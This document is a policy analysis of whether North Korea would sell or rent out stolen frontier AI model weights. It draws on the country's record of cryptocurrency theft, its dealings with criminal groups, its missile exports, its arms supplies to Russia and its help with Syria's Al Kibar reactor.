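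The trade in software flaws gives a better idea of what stolen weights might sell for. A secret flaw is hard to sell for most of the same reasons. The seller can sell it to several people, the buyer wants proof that it works, and it may become worthless as soon as the software maker finds out about it. Brokers have nevertheless built a market, partly by paying in instalments that stop if the maker fixes the flaw. Operation Zero, a Russian broker that sells to Russian customers, offered up to $20 million in 2023 for a way to take over a phone completely.

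Thieves tend to get less than the advertised prices. Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing at least eight hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. Prosecutors put the contractor's loss at $35 million, but Williams received about $1.3 million. A frontier model should sell for more than any single hacking tool because it can do more, but it would have to sell for more than a hundred times the best price on Operation Zero's list to match the $2.7 billion that Binance might bring in.

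Some obvious customers also have alternatives. China has its own strong models and skilled hackers, so it has little reason to pay North Korea for an American model unless it has failed to steal one itself. Russia and Iran are more plausible buyers because they are further behind, but both could download Chinese open-weight models for free.

### Selling to criminals

North Korean hackers have dealt with foreign criminals for years, as both customers and contractors. They are customers of the Chinese launderers. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that a North Korean group it calls Moonstone Sleet had begun using Qilin, a ransomware program that its Russian-speaking developers rent out for a share of each ransom. According to a 2020 US government advisory, outside clients had also paid North Korean hackers to hack websites and extort people.

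The partnership with a group called Play is harder to classify. The security company Palo Alto Networks found in 2024 that Andariel had broken into a company's network in May, and that someone used the same stolen account there before Play's ransomware appeared in September. Palo Alto Networks could not tell whether Andariel had joined in the extortion or only sold its access.

North Korean hackers have also in some cases sold stolen data in coordination with Russian ransomware groups, according to The Korea Daily. The sanctions monitors' report lists "Selling Exploits and Stolen Data" as one of the ways they make money. These dealings are the closest precedent for selling weights to non-state buyers, and they make it hard to argue that North Korea would refuse such buyers on principle or would not know where to find them.

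Finding buyers would be the harder part. Most criminals want help with scams, phishing and malware, and HexagonalRodent, the North Korean group that stole from job seekers, did all three with ordinary commercial AI tools. Open-weight models with their refusal training removed are free, while a gang that bought stolen weights would also need an expensive server and someone who could run it. A ransomware group with millions of dollars and a few good engineers might still want a model that could find new software flaws on its own. But that group would then have a strong incentive to sell copies, and North Korea would have no way to stop it.

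### Renting out access

Renting solves the copying problem, because customers can use the model without holding the weights. North Korea has rented out a digital product to criminals before. In February 2024, South Korea's intelligence service reported that a North Korean group in the Chinese city of Dandong had built illegal gambling websites for South Korean criminals, charging about $5,000 for a site and $3,000 a month to maintain it. The service identified the group as Kyonghung, a company that also appears in the sanctions monitors' report. The criminals reportedly knew the developers were North Korean and stayed because the price was low.

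If 5,000 customers each paid $200 a month for a frontier model without safeguards, the service would bring in $12 million a year. If a tenth of them were online at any moment, it would need about 40 accelerators, which would cost roughly $1 million a year to rent at $3 an hour each. That would leave a profit of around $11 million a year. TraderTraitor stole that much about every three days, on average, between January 2024 and September 2025.

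A service of that size would be hard to hide. In 2023, the maker of WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards, advertised it to criminals, then closed it within a few months because of the publicity. WormGPT was built on a free open-weight model, so its maker lost little by closing it. If North Korea's service attracted the same attention, police could pose as customers, the developer could compare the answers with its own model's, and governments could look for the machines running it.

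Renting out access to a stolen model would be safer for the public than selling the weights in one way, because North Korea could cut off a customer who started asking about pathogens. It is unclear whether it would read customers' questions.

### What the hackers would give up

The largest cost of going after weights is the money that the best hackers could have stolen in the same time, which the sanctions monitors' list of thefts helps to estimate. Between January 2024 and September 2025, TraderTraitor stole about $2.58 billion in 14 thefts, one every six or seven weeks. That was 91% of the stolen cryptocurrency that the monitors attributed to North Korea. Excluding the Bybit theft, TraderTraitor took about $1.1 billion in 13 thefts, or roughly $640 million a year.

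If the whole group spent a year on an AI company, it would forgo roughly that amount, before laundering costs, even in a year with no record-breaking theft. No precedent for selling stolen information comes close to that amount, and the attempt on the AI company might fail. The monitors also estimate that thefts of money brought in about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024, so the government would be reluctant to give them up. A theft purely for resale is therefore unlikely.

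The argument that stealing money pays better than stealing weights is much weaker for groups other than TraderTraitor. CryptoCore, another North Korean theft group, took about $82 million over the same 21 months, or $47 million a year. IT workers took about $23 million in ten thefts, besides their wages. A stolen model could plausibly sell for more than either group earns from theft in a year. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) criticises the monitors for treating IT workers as an extension of the hacking force. The difference matters here because an IT worker hired by an AI company would draw a salary while looking for the weights, so the search would cost Pyongyang almost nothing. Kimsuky and Andariel already spend much of their time stealing secrets. These groups are probably less able than TraderTraitor to rob a frontier developer, but they would give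 up far less by trying.

Returns from robbing exchanges may also fall. The monitors listed 31 thefts worth $1.19 billion in 2024, but only nine in the first nine months of 2025, and the eight other than Bybit brought in $186 million. Better security may explain part of the drop, although the Bybit theft may also have kept North Korea's best people busy. The later theft from Binance was the largest of all, so the top targets were still worth robbing in late 2026.

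Laundering capacity may limit North Korea's income from theft before its targets' security does. Roughly $2 billion or more from Binance is still waiting to be laundered, and the proceeds of another large theft would have to wait too. So another billion dollars in cryptocurrency is worth less to Pyongyang now than it was in 2024. Payment for stolen weights doesn't have to go through the same brokers, at least if the buyer pays in something other than cryptocurrency.

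If North Korea had already stolen a model for its own hackers or scientists, selling a copy would need only a few negotiators and would not take hackers away from stealing money. North Korea would still have reasons to keep the model to itself, and a few million dollars might not outweigh them, but a desperate or careless official might think the money was worth it.

A buyer could also offer North Korea things that it can't get with money, including stolen bitcoin. Sanctions and export controls keep it from buying advanced aircraft, air defences, submarine technology and high-end chips on the open market. Russia has already traded military help for North Korean weapons. A government that could supply this kind of help or technology might value a frontier model at far more than its cash price. It would also have good reason to guard the weights closely, while the criminals most likely to let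 them spread could offer Pyongyang little that it doesn't already steal.

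## Missile sales: what North Korea sold, to whom, and why the trade shrank

North Korea's record of selling its own weapons is the best guide to whether it would sell a stolen model to another government. Ballistic missiles are the most relevant of these weapons because they can carry nuclear, chemical, biological or conventional warheads, and few states are willing to export them. 38 North's *North Korea's Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market* (2011) ranks North Korea as the leading exporter since it entered the market in 1987, ahead of Russia and China. The Bush administration called it "the world's number one merchant for ballistic missiles" (Pinkston, *Domestic Politics and Stakeholders in the North Korean Missile Development Program*, 2003), although North Korea had made most of its sales by then.

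### Weapons, parts, factories and know-how

North Korea sold finished missiles, production lines, spare parts and the advice of its engineers. A government that buys a production line can make its own missiles for years instead of going back to the seller to replace each one it fires.

| What the seller provides | What the buyer can do | What the buyer still needs | What outsiders could intercept |
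|---|---|---|---|
| Finished missile | Fire it once | Trained crews, and more missiles | The missile |
| Parts and materials | Repair or assemble missiles | A factory and the remaining parts | Each shipment |
| Production line | Build missiles for years | Engineers, metal and some imported parts | The machine tools, once |
| Know-how (drawings, test data, training) | Build, improve or teach others | A factory | Papers and travelling engineers |
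| Model weights | Run the model and copy it without limit | Chips and a few engineers | Probably nothing |

Model weights are most like missile know-how, because the seller keeps a copy. But a government with full missile drawings still has to build a factory, find the right metals and train engineers. Iran and Pakistan both took years to get from North Korean help to a flight test. Stolen weights would be faster to use, because the buyer would need a server and a few people who could set it up.

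In June 1999, Indian customs officers at the port of Kandla inspected a North Korean freighter, the Ku Wol San, whose papers listed water-refining equipment. They found machine tools and parts for making Scuds, the Soviet-designed missiles that North Korea copied, along with boxes of engineering drawings. American officials later concluded that the cargo was going to Libya. A seller today could email the drawings, so officers would find only the machinery.

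### The customers

Joshua Pollack's 2011 study *Ballistic Trajectory* has the most careful public count. Pollack compiled it from annual reports to the US Congress, which round most figures to the nearest ten and group the years into four-year periods. He estimates that developing countries received about 1,200 ballistic missile systems between 1987 and 2009, and that about 500 of them, more than 40%, came from North Korea. There is no comparable count of parts, machinery or advice.

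The trade began around 1980, when Egypt gave North Korea some of its Soviet-supplied Scuds. North Korean engineers took them apart and learned to build their own. Egypt later became a customer, allegedly buying components from around 1990. Satellite images show that Egypt greatly expanded its missile facilities between 2001 and 2009, but Pollack found too little public information to judge how much it still relied on North Korea.

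Iran was the first big buyer. During the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, Iraq fired Scuds at Iranian cities, and from 1985 Iran fired back with Soviet Scuds from Libya and Syria. When it needed more, it turned to North Korea, which reportedly agreed in 1987 to supply 90 to 100 missiles as part of an arms package worth about $500 million. In the early 1990s Iran also acquired the Nodong, a North Korean missile with a range of at least 1,000 kilometres, and the technology to produce it. Iran's version, the Shahab-3, first flew in July 1998. By 2010 American intelligence agencies thought Iran was close to making its own missiles without help, although it was almost certainly still buying key components from North Korea and others.

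Pakistan made a similar deal in the mid-1990s and tested its version of the Nodong, the Ghauri, in April 1998. Many analysts suspect that it gave North Korea uranium enrichment technology in exchange for the missiles. In his 2006 memoir, Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote that the scientist A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen enrichment centrifuges, but insisted that the government had bought the missiles with cash.

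Syria bought a longer-range version of the Scud in the early 1990s and then, like Egypt, moved towards buying parts and making more of the missile itself. Libya also bought Scuds. The United Arab Emirates received a first batch of 18 to 24 Scuds in 1988, according to a declassified American intelligence estimate, and Yemen was buying them by about 2000. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that North Korea had also offered short-range missiles to Sudan.

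The best-known sale was to Yemen. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a North Korean ship, the So San, and found 15 Scuds hidden under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had bought them legally, and the United States let the ship go because international law gave it no grounds to keep the cargo. Yemen promised that this would be its last such purchase and that it would not pass the missiles on.

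North Korea did not always deliver what buyers had paid for. Between 1999 and 2002, Iraqi officials at their embassy in Damascus negotiated for North Korean missile technology despite a UN embargo on Iraq. American weapons inspectors later reported that Iraq had paid about $10 million and received neither the goods nor a refund. A government thinking of buying stolen weights from North Korea would have reason to consider this risk, since it could not go to court to recover its money.

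Every known buyer of complete missiles was a government. Iran, Libya and Syria were enemies of the United States, while Egypt, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates were its partners. Pollack describes North Korea in this period as willing to sell to seemingly anyone. It sold to governments that might have used the missiles against each other, and it doesn't seem to have cared much what they did with them.

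### Why the sales fell

By Pollack's count, North Korea delivered more than 80% of its missile exports before 1994. He counts only about 100 in the next 16 years, though these were still almost two-thirds of all missiles sold worldwide in that period.

The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to get countries to search suspicious ships and aircraft. Pollack found no sign in the numbers that it had reduced North Korea's missile shipments, because the fall had come ten years earlier. In 2005, however, a Danish ambassador claimed that the initiative had cut shipments significantly, and the US State Department agreed. The UN did not ban North Korean missile exports until 2006.

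He thinks demand fell instead. Iran and Pakistan learned to make their own missiles, and Syria and Egypt needed parts more than finished weapons. Seizures of North Korean cargo fit this explanation. Most seizures of missile parts and materials took place between 1996 and 2000, when North Korea was delivering the fewest complete missiles. After 2000 these became rarer, while seizures of its rockets, tanks and other arms increased. If North Korea had simply become better at smuggling, both kinds should have become rarer. Seizures are not a random sample, but the difference is hard to explain otherwise.

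The buyers with less industry, such as the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, had as many missiles as they wanted. A few dozen Scuds were enough for prestige or to deter a neighbour, and these governments never used theirs against another country. The 1991 Gulf War also made Scuds look outdated. Iraq fired them at Israel, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Qatar but still lost, while American aircraft, cruise missiles and missile defences impressed observers.

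This gave the United States something to offer. The United Arab Emirates, which had North Korean Scuds, and Saudi Arabia, which had bought Chinese missiles, could both get aircraft and missile defences from the West. Buying more ballistic missiles elsewhere would only have irritated Washington. Libya made the largest concession in 2003, when it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and American and British teams took the missiles away.

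Sanctions still did some damage to the trade. The UN Security Council banned North Korean exports of missiles and other heavy weapons in 2006 and extended the ban to all arms in 2009. In 2008 the United States thanked Central Asian governments for helping to stop a North Korean flight to Iran. Small Arms Survey's *Covert Carriers* describes North Korean diplomats travelling on false passports to continue arms smuggling despite a travel ban. These obstacles make the trade more expensive, and they worry customers more than they worry North Korea, which has little reputation left to lose.

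Andrea Berger, then at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, studied North Korea's remaining customers in her book *Target Markets*. NK News' *Syria, Iran among N. Korea's "resilient" customers* reports that she counted Syria, Iran, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Burma and Cuba among the most steadfast. They kept buying despite sanctions, often because of old political and military ties. Ethiopia would probably have preferred another supplier, but it had arms factories and equipment that depended on North Korean help. The Republic of the Congo seems to have known little about the rules and wanted cheap repairs for old vehicles. Berger found that outside pressure works far better on reluctant or casual buyers than on steadfast ones, and most of the known customers were steadfast.

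She also thought sanctions had a slower effect, because they kept North Korea from getting modern designs. By 2015 it was selling repairs and variations on Cold War weapons, which she expected fewer armies to need each year. That forecast was reasonable at the time, but it did not allow for a very large war between armies that still used Soviet guns.

North Korea continued missile cooperation with its loyal customers on a smaller scale. UN investigators reported cooperation with Syria as late as 2019 and with Iran as late as 2020, according to a study that The Republic of Agora (2023) republished. The study also mentions *The Mole*, a documentary in which a man posing as an arms dealer visits Pyongyang in 2017 and is offered short- and intermediate-range missiles. Nobody has confirmed that the offer was genuine.

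### A billion dollars a year to stop

North Korea has also sought payment for promising not to sell missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Negotiating an End to North Korea's Missile-Making*, Israel opened talks in Pyongyang in October 1992 because it was worried about sales to Iran. The following January, Israel offered diplomatic relations and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment and technical help for mining and farming. It then broke off the talks because the United States, which wanted to keep up the pressure over North Korea's nuclear programme, insisted.

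The United States started its own talks with North Korea in 1996. In June 1998 North Korea publicly acknowledged exporting missiles and explained why: "Our missile export is aimed at obtaining foreign money we need at present." It said that if the Americans wanted the exports to end, they should lift their economic embargo and compensate it for its losses. Its negotiators asked for $1 billion a year. At the fifth round of talks, in Kuala Lumpur in July 2000, the American negotiator Robert Einhorn again refused to pay. Washington File's *Einhorn Press Conference on N. Korea Missile Talks* (2000) records him offering gradual economic normalisation instead and ruling out cash for stopping something he said North Korea should not have been doing.

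A month later Kim Jong Il told visiting South Korean media executives that his country sold missiles to Iran and Syria for hard currency, according to Wagner's *U.S.-North Korea Missile, Terrorism Talks Resume*. The US State Department estimated that missile sales had earned North Korea nearly $1 billion over the previous decade, according to the Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Update* (2000). That is about $100 million a year, a tenth of the compensation it wanted.

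The demand may have been an opening bid. It may also have covered more than lost sales, since the North Korean negotiator Jang Chang Chon spoke of "political and economic losses". The Arms Control Association article argues that North Korea most wanted a political settlement with the United States, South Korea and Japan that would make it secure, and that it cooperated whenever the other side did. Its author was arguing for such a settlement, so he had reason to read North Korea's behaviour generously. But after Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, visited Pyongyang that October, American officials said that Kim had been willing to end exports in return for food and other goods instead of cash. Further talks in November failed to settle the details, and the incoming Bush administration did not continue the negotiations.

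The talks suggest that a weapons trade could be worth more to Pyongyang as a bargaining chip than as a business. North Korea might use a stolen model the same way, by getting a government to pay it not to pass the weights to anyone else. However, American satellites and navies had some chance of noticing another shipment of Scuds, while a promise about weights would be as hard to check as one made to a developer that paid a ransom. A government that understood this would offer little, which would give North Korea less reason to keep the weights to itself.

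### Shells, missiles and troops for Russia

Since August 2023 North Korea has supplied Russia's war against Ukraine, a far larger trade than its missile sales ever were. South Korean military intelligence estimated in March 2026 that North Korea had sent 33,000 containers of military supplies, which could hold more than 15 million 152-millimetre artillery shells (Yonhap's *N. Korea ships 33,000 containers of weapons to Russia*). It also counted 220 artillery pieces and more than 16,000 troops that North Korea had sent.

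The 15 million figure is probably too high as a count of shells. It works out at about 455 shells, or roughly 20 tonnes, per container. That is close to a full load, so the figure seems to be based on nearly every container being packed with shells. The exiled Russian news outlet Important Stories and the British non-profit Open Source Centre separately tracked the ships. Four Russian vessels made at least 112 voyages while claiming to be heading for the South Korean port of Busan. The investigators identified the real route from satellite data and photographs that sailors posted online, and estimated deliveries at up to 11 million shells and rockets (The Insider's *North Korea supplied Russia with up to 11 million pieces of ammunition* (2026)). Even the lower figure would have supplied most of the shells that Russia fired at the front for long periods.

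Deliveries have slowed. South Korea's count rose from 28,000 containers in July 2025 to 33,000 in March 2026, or about 600 a month, compared with about 1,200 a month before July 2025. In August 2026 the defence ministry still put the total at more than 15 million rounds, though it said short-range ballistic missiles were continuing to arrive (Reuters' *North Korea preparing further Russia troop deployments, no sign move imminent* (2026)). North Korea may be running out of old stock, Russia may be making more of its own shells, or more shipments may be going by rail, where they are harder to see.

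The Korea Times' *NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says* (2026) reports an estimate by Lim Soo-ho of INSS, a South Korean institute, that the arms and troops North Korea sent to Russia were worth about $11 billion by late 2025. He projects about $16 billion by the end of 2026 if the support continues at the same rate. That increase of $5 billion a year is more than twenty times North Korea's annual missile export earnings in the 1990s, adjusted for inflation. The projection looks high given the slowdown in shipments, and it measures the value of what North Korea supplied, not how much Russia has paid, which is much less clear.

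Russia pays partly in goods and technology. In May 2025 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reported that Russia had provided air-defence equipment, electronic jamming systems and more than a million barrels of oil. It also found that Russia had shared data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, which had helped to improve their guidance. In September 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, claimed that Russia had helped North Korea set up an attack-drone factory in return for military aid (Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea preparing 10,000 troop deployment to Russia, Zelensky warns*). North Korea is also thought to want help with spy satellites, smaller nuclear warheads and nuclear-powered submarines, but South Korean military intelligence saw signs that cooperation on defence technology was falling short of North Korea's hopes.

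North Koreans are learning about drones inside Russia as well. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 15,000 to 30,000 North Koreans worked there in 2025, most of them making military drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia using North Korean laborers on student visas to illicitly build drones*. The report draws mostly on information from the team's 11 member governments. Russia brought many of the workers in on student visas. They earn about $7,500 a year each, or $110 million to $225 million in total, and the North Korean government takes most of it. The skills they bring home may be worth more to the government than the wages.

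The partnership may now be under strain. On 26 November 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that North Korea had temporarily stopped sending Russia ballistic missiles and shells because of a quarrel over Russia's approach to South Korea (Bremer 2026, *Kyiv claims North Korea temporarily halted arms shipments to Russia over dispute*). Kim Jong Un reportedly made the decision himself, but the Kyiv Independent could not verify any of this (*North Korea pauses military aid to Russia, Ukrainian intelligence says*). The claim also fits badly with Zelensky's statement about ten days earlier that North Korean missile deliveries were increasing and had reached dozens a month (Yeni Şafak, *Putin hails North Korean troops' role in Kursk at Kremlin talks*).

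If the halt is real, it suggests that Kim keeps close control of arms exports and will give up income to make a political point. That would make a quiet sale of weights by a lower official less likely, and a sale could depend on Kim's judgement of what he might get for it.

Russia has also weakened the sanctions on North Korea, which had depended on the great powers' willingness to enforce them. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it voted for the arms embargo, but it later became the largest known buyer of North Korean arms in breach of that embargo. In 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

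### What would slow the sale of a file

North Korea is not known to have sold a nuclear warhead or an intercontinental missile. In 2011 Pollack could find no reported buyer for its newest short-range missiles, which use solid fuel and so need less preparation before launch. Russia has since received the KN-23, a much better solid-fuel short-range missile. North Korea kept its best short-range missiles to itself until a customer badly needed them and could offer something North Korea couldn't buy elsewhere. Russia could be a similar customer for a stolen model, although it would have less need of one as long as good open-weight models are free.

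What shrank the missile trade would do much less to stop a sale of weights. Searching ships and refusing permission for flights would not stop an encrypted file, which a seller could send in hours or days. Governments could still intercept payment in weapons or machinery, but not if it crossed the border between Russia and North Korea by train, because no third country can inspect trains there.

American offers to buyers worked partly because missiles are hard to hide and easy to count. In 1988 American intelligence detected Chinese missiles in Saudi Arabia, and Washington and Riyadh quarrelled openly over them. When Libya gave up its missiles, inspectors could watch them leave. A model on a few servers would be much harder to detect by satellite, and a government that agreed to delete its copy could keep another. An offer might still persuade a government not to buy a model if Washington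 heard of the deal in time.

Missile sales shrank mainly because customers learned to make their own missiles. This is the least reassuring reason for the decline, because it reduced North Korea's sales by spreading the ability to make missiles. Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratories was marketing missiles built on North Korean technology by about 1999, and Iran later offered at least one type of its own for export. A buyer of model weights could pass on an identical copy on the first day, without having to learn anything first. North Korea's sales would end quickly, probably after one or two customers, but the weights would keep spreading.

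The spread of any model weights North Korea sold would depend on how well each buyer guarded its copy. Yemen's government promised not to pass on its Scuds, but it lost control of them. Houthi rebels took the capital in 2014, and the following year they and their allies in the army fired a Scud at Saudi Arabia.

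## The reactor in Syria and the uranium sent to Libya

North Korea's missile customers still had to find warheads, and it helped at least one of them towards a nuclear warhead. Its engineers helped Syria build a reactor suited to making plutonium for bombs. American officials believe that uranium found in Libya also came from North Korea. The reactor is the best evidence that Pyongyang has been reckless about what it sells.

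### Why this type of reactor suits bomb-makers

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so governments make it in reactors. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, which splits easily. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei and keep the reaction going, while uranium-238 absorbs others and turns into plutonium-239 within days.

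Fission releases neutrons that move too fast to split much uranium-235, so the reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows them down. Most power stations use ordinary water, which absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel must be enriched. Graphite absorbs far fewer, so a graphite-moderated reactor can run on natural uranium. In a gas-cooled version, carbon dioxide flows through channels in the graphite and carries away the heat.

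A government with this kind of reactor can get plutonium without building an enrichment plant. A power company leaves fuel in a reactor for a long time to get more energy from it, but this builds up plutonium-240, which makes a bomb harder to design. To make a bomb, the government can take the fuel out early. Chemists then dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing.

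North Korea's own reactor of this type, at Yongbyon, has run since 1986 and produces at least 20 megawatts of heat. Each megawatt of heat sustained for a day yields about 0.9 grams of plutonium, so 300 days of operation give:

$$20 \times 300 \times 0.9 = 5{,}400 \text{ grams}$$

That is enough for about one bomb a year. American intelligence judged the Syrian reactor to be of similar size.

### From first contacts to the Israeli strike

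The fullest public account of the project is the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), in which unnamed officials took questions from reporters on 24 April. They said that nuclear cooperation probably began as early as 1997, under Hafez al-Assad. Senior staff from Yongbyon visited Syria several times before construction started in 2001, under his son Bashar. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a part for a gas-cooled reactor.

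By 2003 American analysts thought the contacts were probably nuclear, but they didn't know where the work was. In 2005 they learned of a joint project in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, and satellite images then revealed a large building near the Euphrates at Al Kibar. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, calls it the Dair Alzour site. The Syrians had put thin walls and a false roof around the building to hide its outline, which was much like that of the Yongbyon reactor building, so it did not look like a reactor from above.

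In the spring of 2007, the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building. Officials would not say how it got them. David Makovsky reported in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that Israeli agents had copied them from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. Analysts matched windows, doors and ducts in the photographs with the satellite images to confirm that both showed the same building.

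The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel under construction. The vertical tubes in its top, for control rods and refueling, were arranged much like those at Yongbyon. The building had no power lines, and the officials thought the reactor was poorly suited to research. Pipes ran from the Euphrates to an underground tank that would supply cooling water.

Washington considered combining diplomacy with the threat of force. Israel regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence and bombed it on 6 September 2007, without asking for American approval, according to the officials. Syria had not yet loaded any fuel, but the officials thought it could have started the reactor after weeks or months of testing.

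Syria blew up what was left of the building on 10 October and buried the remains. North Korean advisers probably helped assess the damage, and a high-level North Korean delegation visited Syria soon after the strike. Israel did not publicly admit to the attack until March 2018 (IAEA, 2025).

### How sure the Americans were

The United States kept its evidence secret for seven months, which angered members of Congress. Officials said they had not wanted to provoke Syria into retaliating, according to the Washington Times (2008). When they released the evidence, they gave a separate level of confidence for each of the four things they had told President George W. Bush.

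| Judgement | Confidence | Main evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs, satellite images and the concrete structures that the demolition exposed |
| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear work for about a decade | High | Visits, purchases and a cargo shipment in 2006 |
| North Koreans helped to build this reactor | Medium at the time of the strike, higher afterwards | The design, North Korean nuclear officials in the area and the contacts after the strike |
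| Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons | Low | Analysts had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead |

The officials believed the reactor was for weapons because they could see no other use for it. They rated their confidence low because this belief was mostly inference. A reporter pointed out that the project made no sense without a reprocessing plant, and one official agreed.

Another reporter pointed out, reasonably, that Syria might have got the plans from somewhere other than North Korea. The Yongbyon reactor resembles Calder Hall, a British reactor from the 1950s whose design had been available for decades. The officials argued in their video that only North Korea had built such reactors in the previous 35 years. The stronger evidence was of contact between the two countries' nuclear officials. One photograph, undated but taken in Syria, showed Chon Chibu, the head of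 Yongbyon's fuel factory, beside the head of Syria's atomic energy commission.

### Syria's denials and the doubters

Syria denied that the building was a reactor. *US Lawmakers Discuss North Korea's Possible Nuclear Ties to Syria* (Robinson, 2008) reports that it also denied receiving North Korean help. IAEA inspectors visited the site in June 2008 and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from the bombs that had destroyed the building, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. It said the graphite, pumps and barite (a dense mineral used in radiation shielding) it had tried to buy were for civilian purposes. IAEA (2010) concluded that all of these could have been used in a reactor, and that Syria's account of the barite did not fit the agency's other information.

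Some outsiders were also sceptical. The United States had justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq with intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. The journalist Seymour Hersh questioned the case for the strike in *The New Yorker* in February 2008. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in June 2008 that he had seen no evidence that Syria had the staff or the fuel for a large nuclear programme. Yousry Abushady, a former IAEA inspector who knew the Yongbyon reactor well, later argued that the Syrian building was too short to hold a similar reactor and that inspectors should have found graphite in the debris.

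The IAEA nevertheless agreed with the United States. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (May 2011), it judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described this as the agency's first clear official assessment. In June the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against the board's resolution, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), and the Council took no action.

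The missing fuel remained the best reason for doubt. A reactor like this needs tens of tonnes of uranium, and the Carnegie Endowment (2013) pointed out that nobody looking for it in Syria was known to have seen any.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Syria's government changed in December 2024, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, gave the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025. In samples taken in 2024, the agency had already found uranium particles at one of three related locations. Some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel, according to Shetty (2025).

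The fuel turned up in 2026. On 17 July Syria told the IAEA about a site that Assad's government had never declared. Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026) reported that Washington had arranged an agreement over "Site 99", where Israeli officials said that government had stored material from the reactor project. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, visited the undeclared site in August. He said in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) that his inspectors had to knock down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium.

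IAEA inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. According to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods, and Syria had made the fuel itself. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so the rods were roughly one full load for a reactor of that size.

Excavators at the bombed site also uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA found consistent with a reactor. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the agency connected one of three related locations with "planned reprocessing activities". This begins to fill the largest gap in the American case that the reactor was meant for weapons. However, Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* points out that the agency did not report that Syria had separated any plutonium. Grossi called the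 design very efficient for producing weapons material but added that "intentions cannot be judged".

These findings resolve the doubts about fuel and make it very hard to argue that the building wasn't a reactor. They add less evidence of North Korean involvement. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) describes the reactor as similar to the one at Yongbyon, which supports the link but doesn't show who helped to build it.

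On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. Two days earlier, Grossi told reporters that he had no mandate for now to investigate a North Korean connection, the Greek news site Newsbeast reported. Pescali (2026), in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, argues that the agency has closed the legal case without explaining the North Korean suppliers' role, and that no UN panel remains to track them. Excavation continues, so evidence could still emerge.

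### What North Korea supplied, and what it earned

North Korea probably supplied the design, visiting engineers, help buying parts abroad and at least one cargo. It may also have taught the Syrians to make fuel. The photograph of Chon Chibu looks more significant now that inspectors have confirmed a fuel plant in Syria, but nobody has published evidence that his staff worked there.

The fuel plant was in Syria, but it is still unclear whether the uranium ore or concentrate came from Syria, North Korea or another country. It is also unknown whether North Korea had promised to help with reprocessing, which it had done at Yongbyon for years, or with designing a warhead.

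Two of the American officials said North Korea's motive was cash. They had considered whether the plutonium was meant for North Korea and judged that the reactor was "in Syria for Syria". They refused to give the price. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that US intelligence agencies were not sure who had paid, because Assad's government was short of money. One theory was that Iran had paid. In 2009 Hans Rühle, a former German defence official, cited an Israeli estimate that Iran had paid $1 billion to $2 billion. Nobody has confirmed this, and the American officials had said in 2008 that they knew of no nuclear connection between Iran and North Korea.

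If the estimate were right, the reactor would have earned at least ten times as much as North Korea made from missiles in an average year of the 1990s. Even a tenth of that sum would have been valuable to a government whose people had just lived through a famine, and North Korea might hope to get about that much from a government for stolen model weights. In Syria, it accepted the risk of war in the Middle East for a payment of about that size, or perhaps a larger one.

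### What the deal cost North Korea

North Korea faced almost no visible penalty for the reactor at Al Kibar. When Israel bombed it, the United States was negotiating with North Korea over Yongbyon in the six-party talks, which also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. On 3 October 2007, less than a month after the strike, the six governments announced a new agreement, which the American negotiators had accepted knowing about the Syrian reactor. North Korea would disable its main facilities at Yongbyon and declare all its nuclear programmes in return for fuel oil and better relations with Washington. It also reaffirmed a promise not to transfer nuclear materials, technology or know-how.

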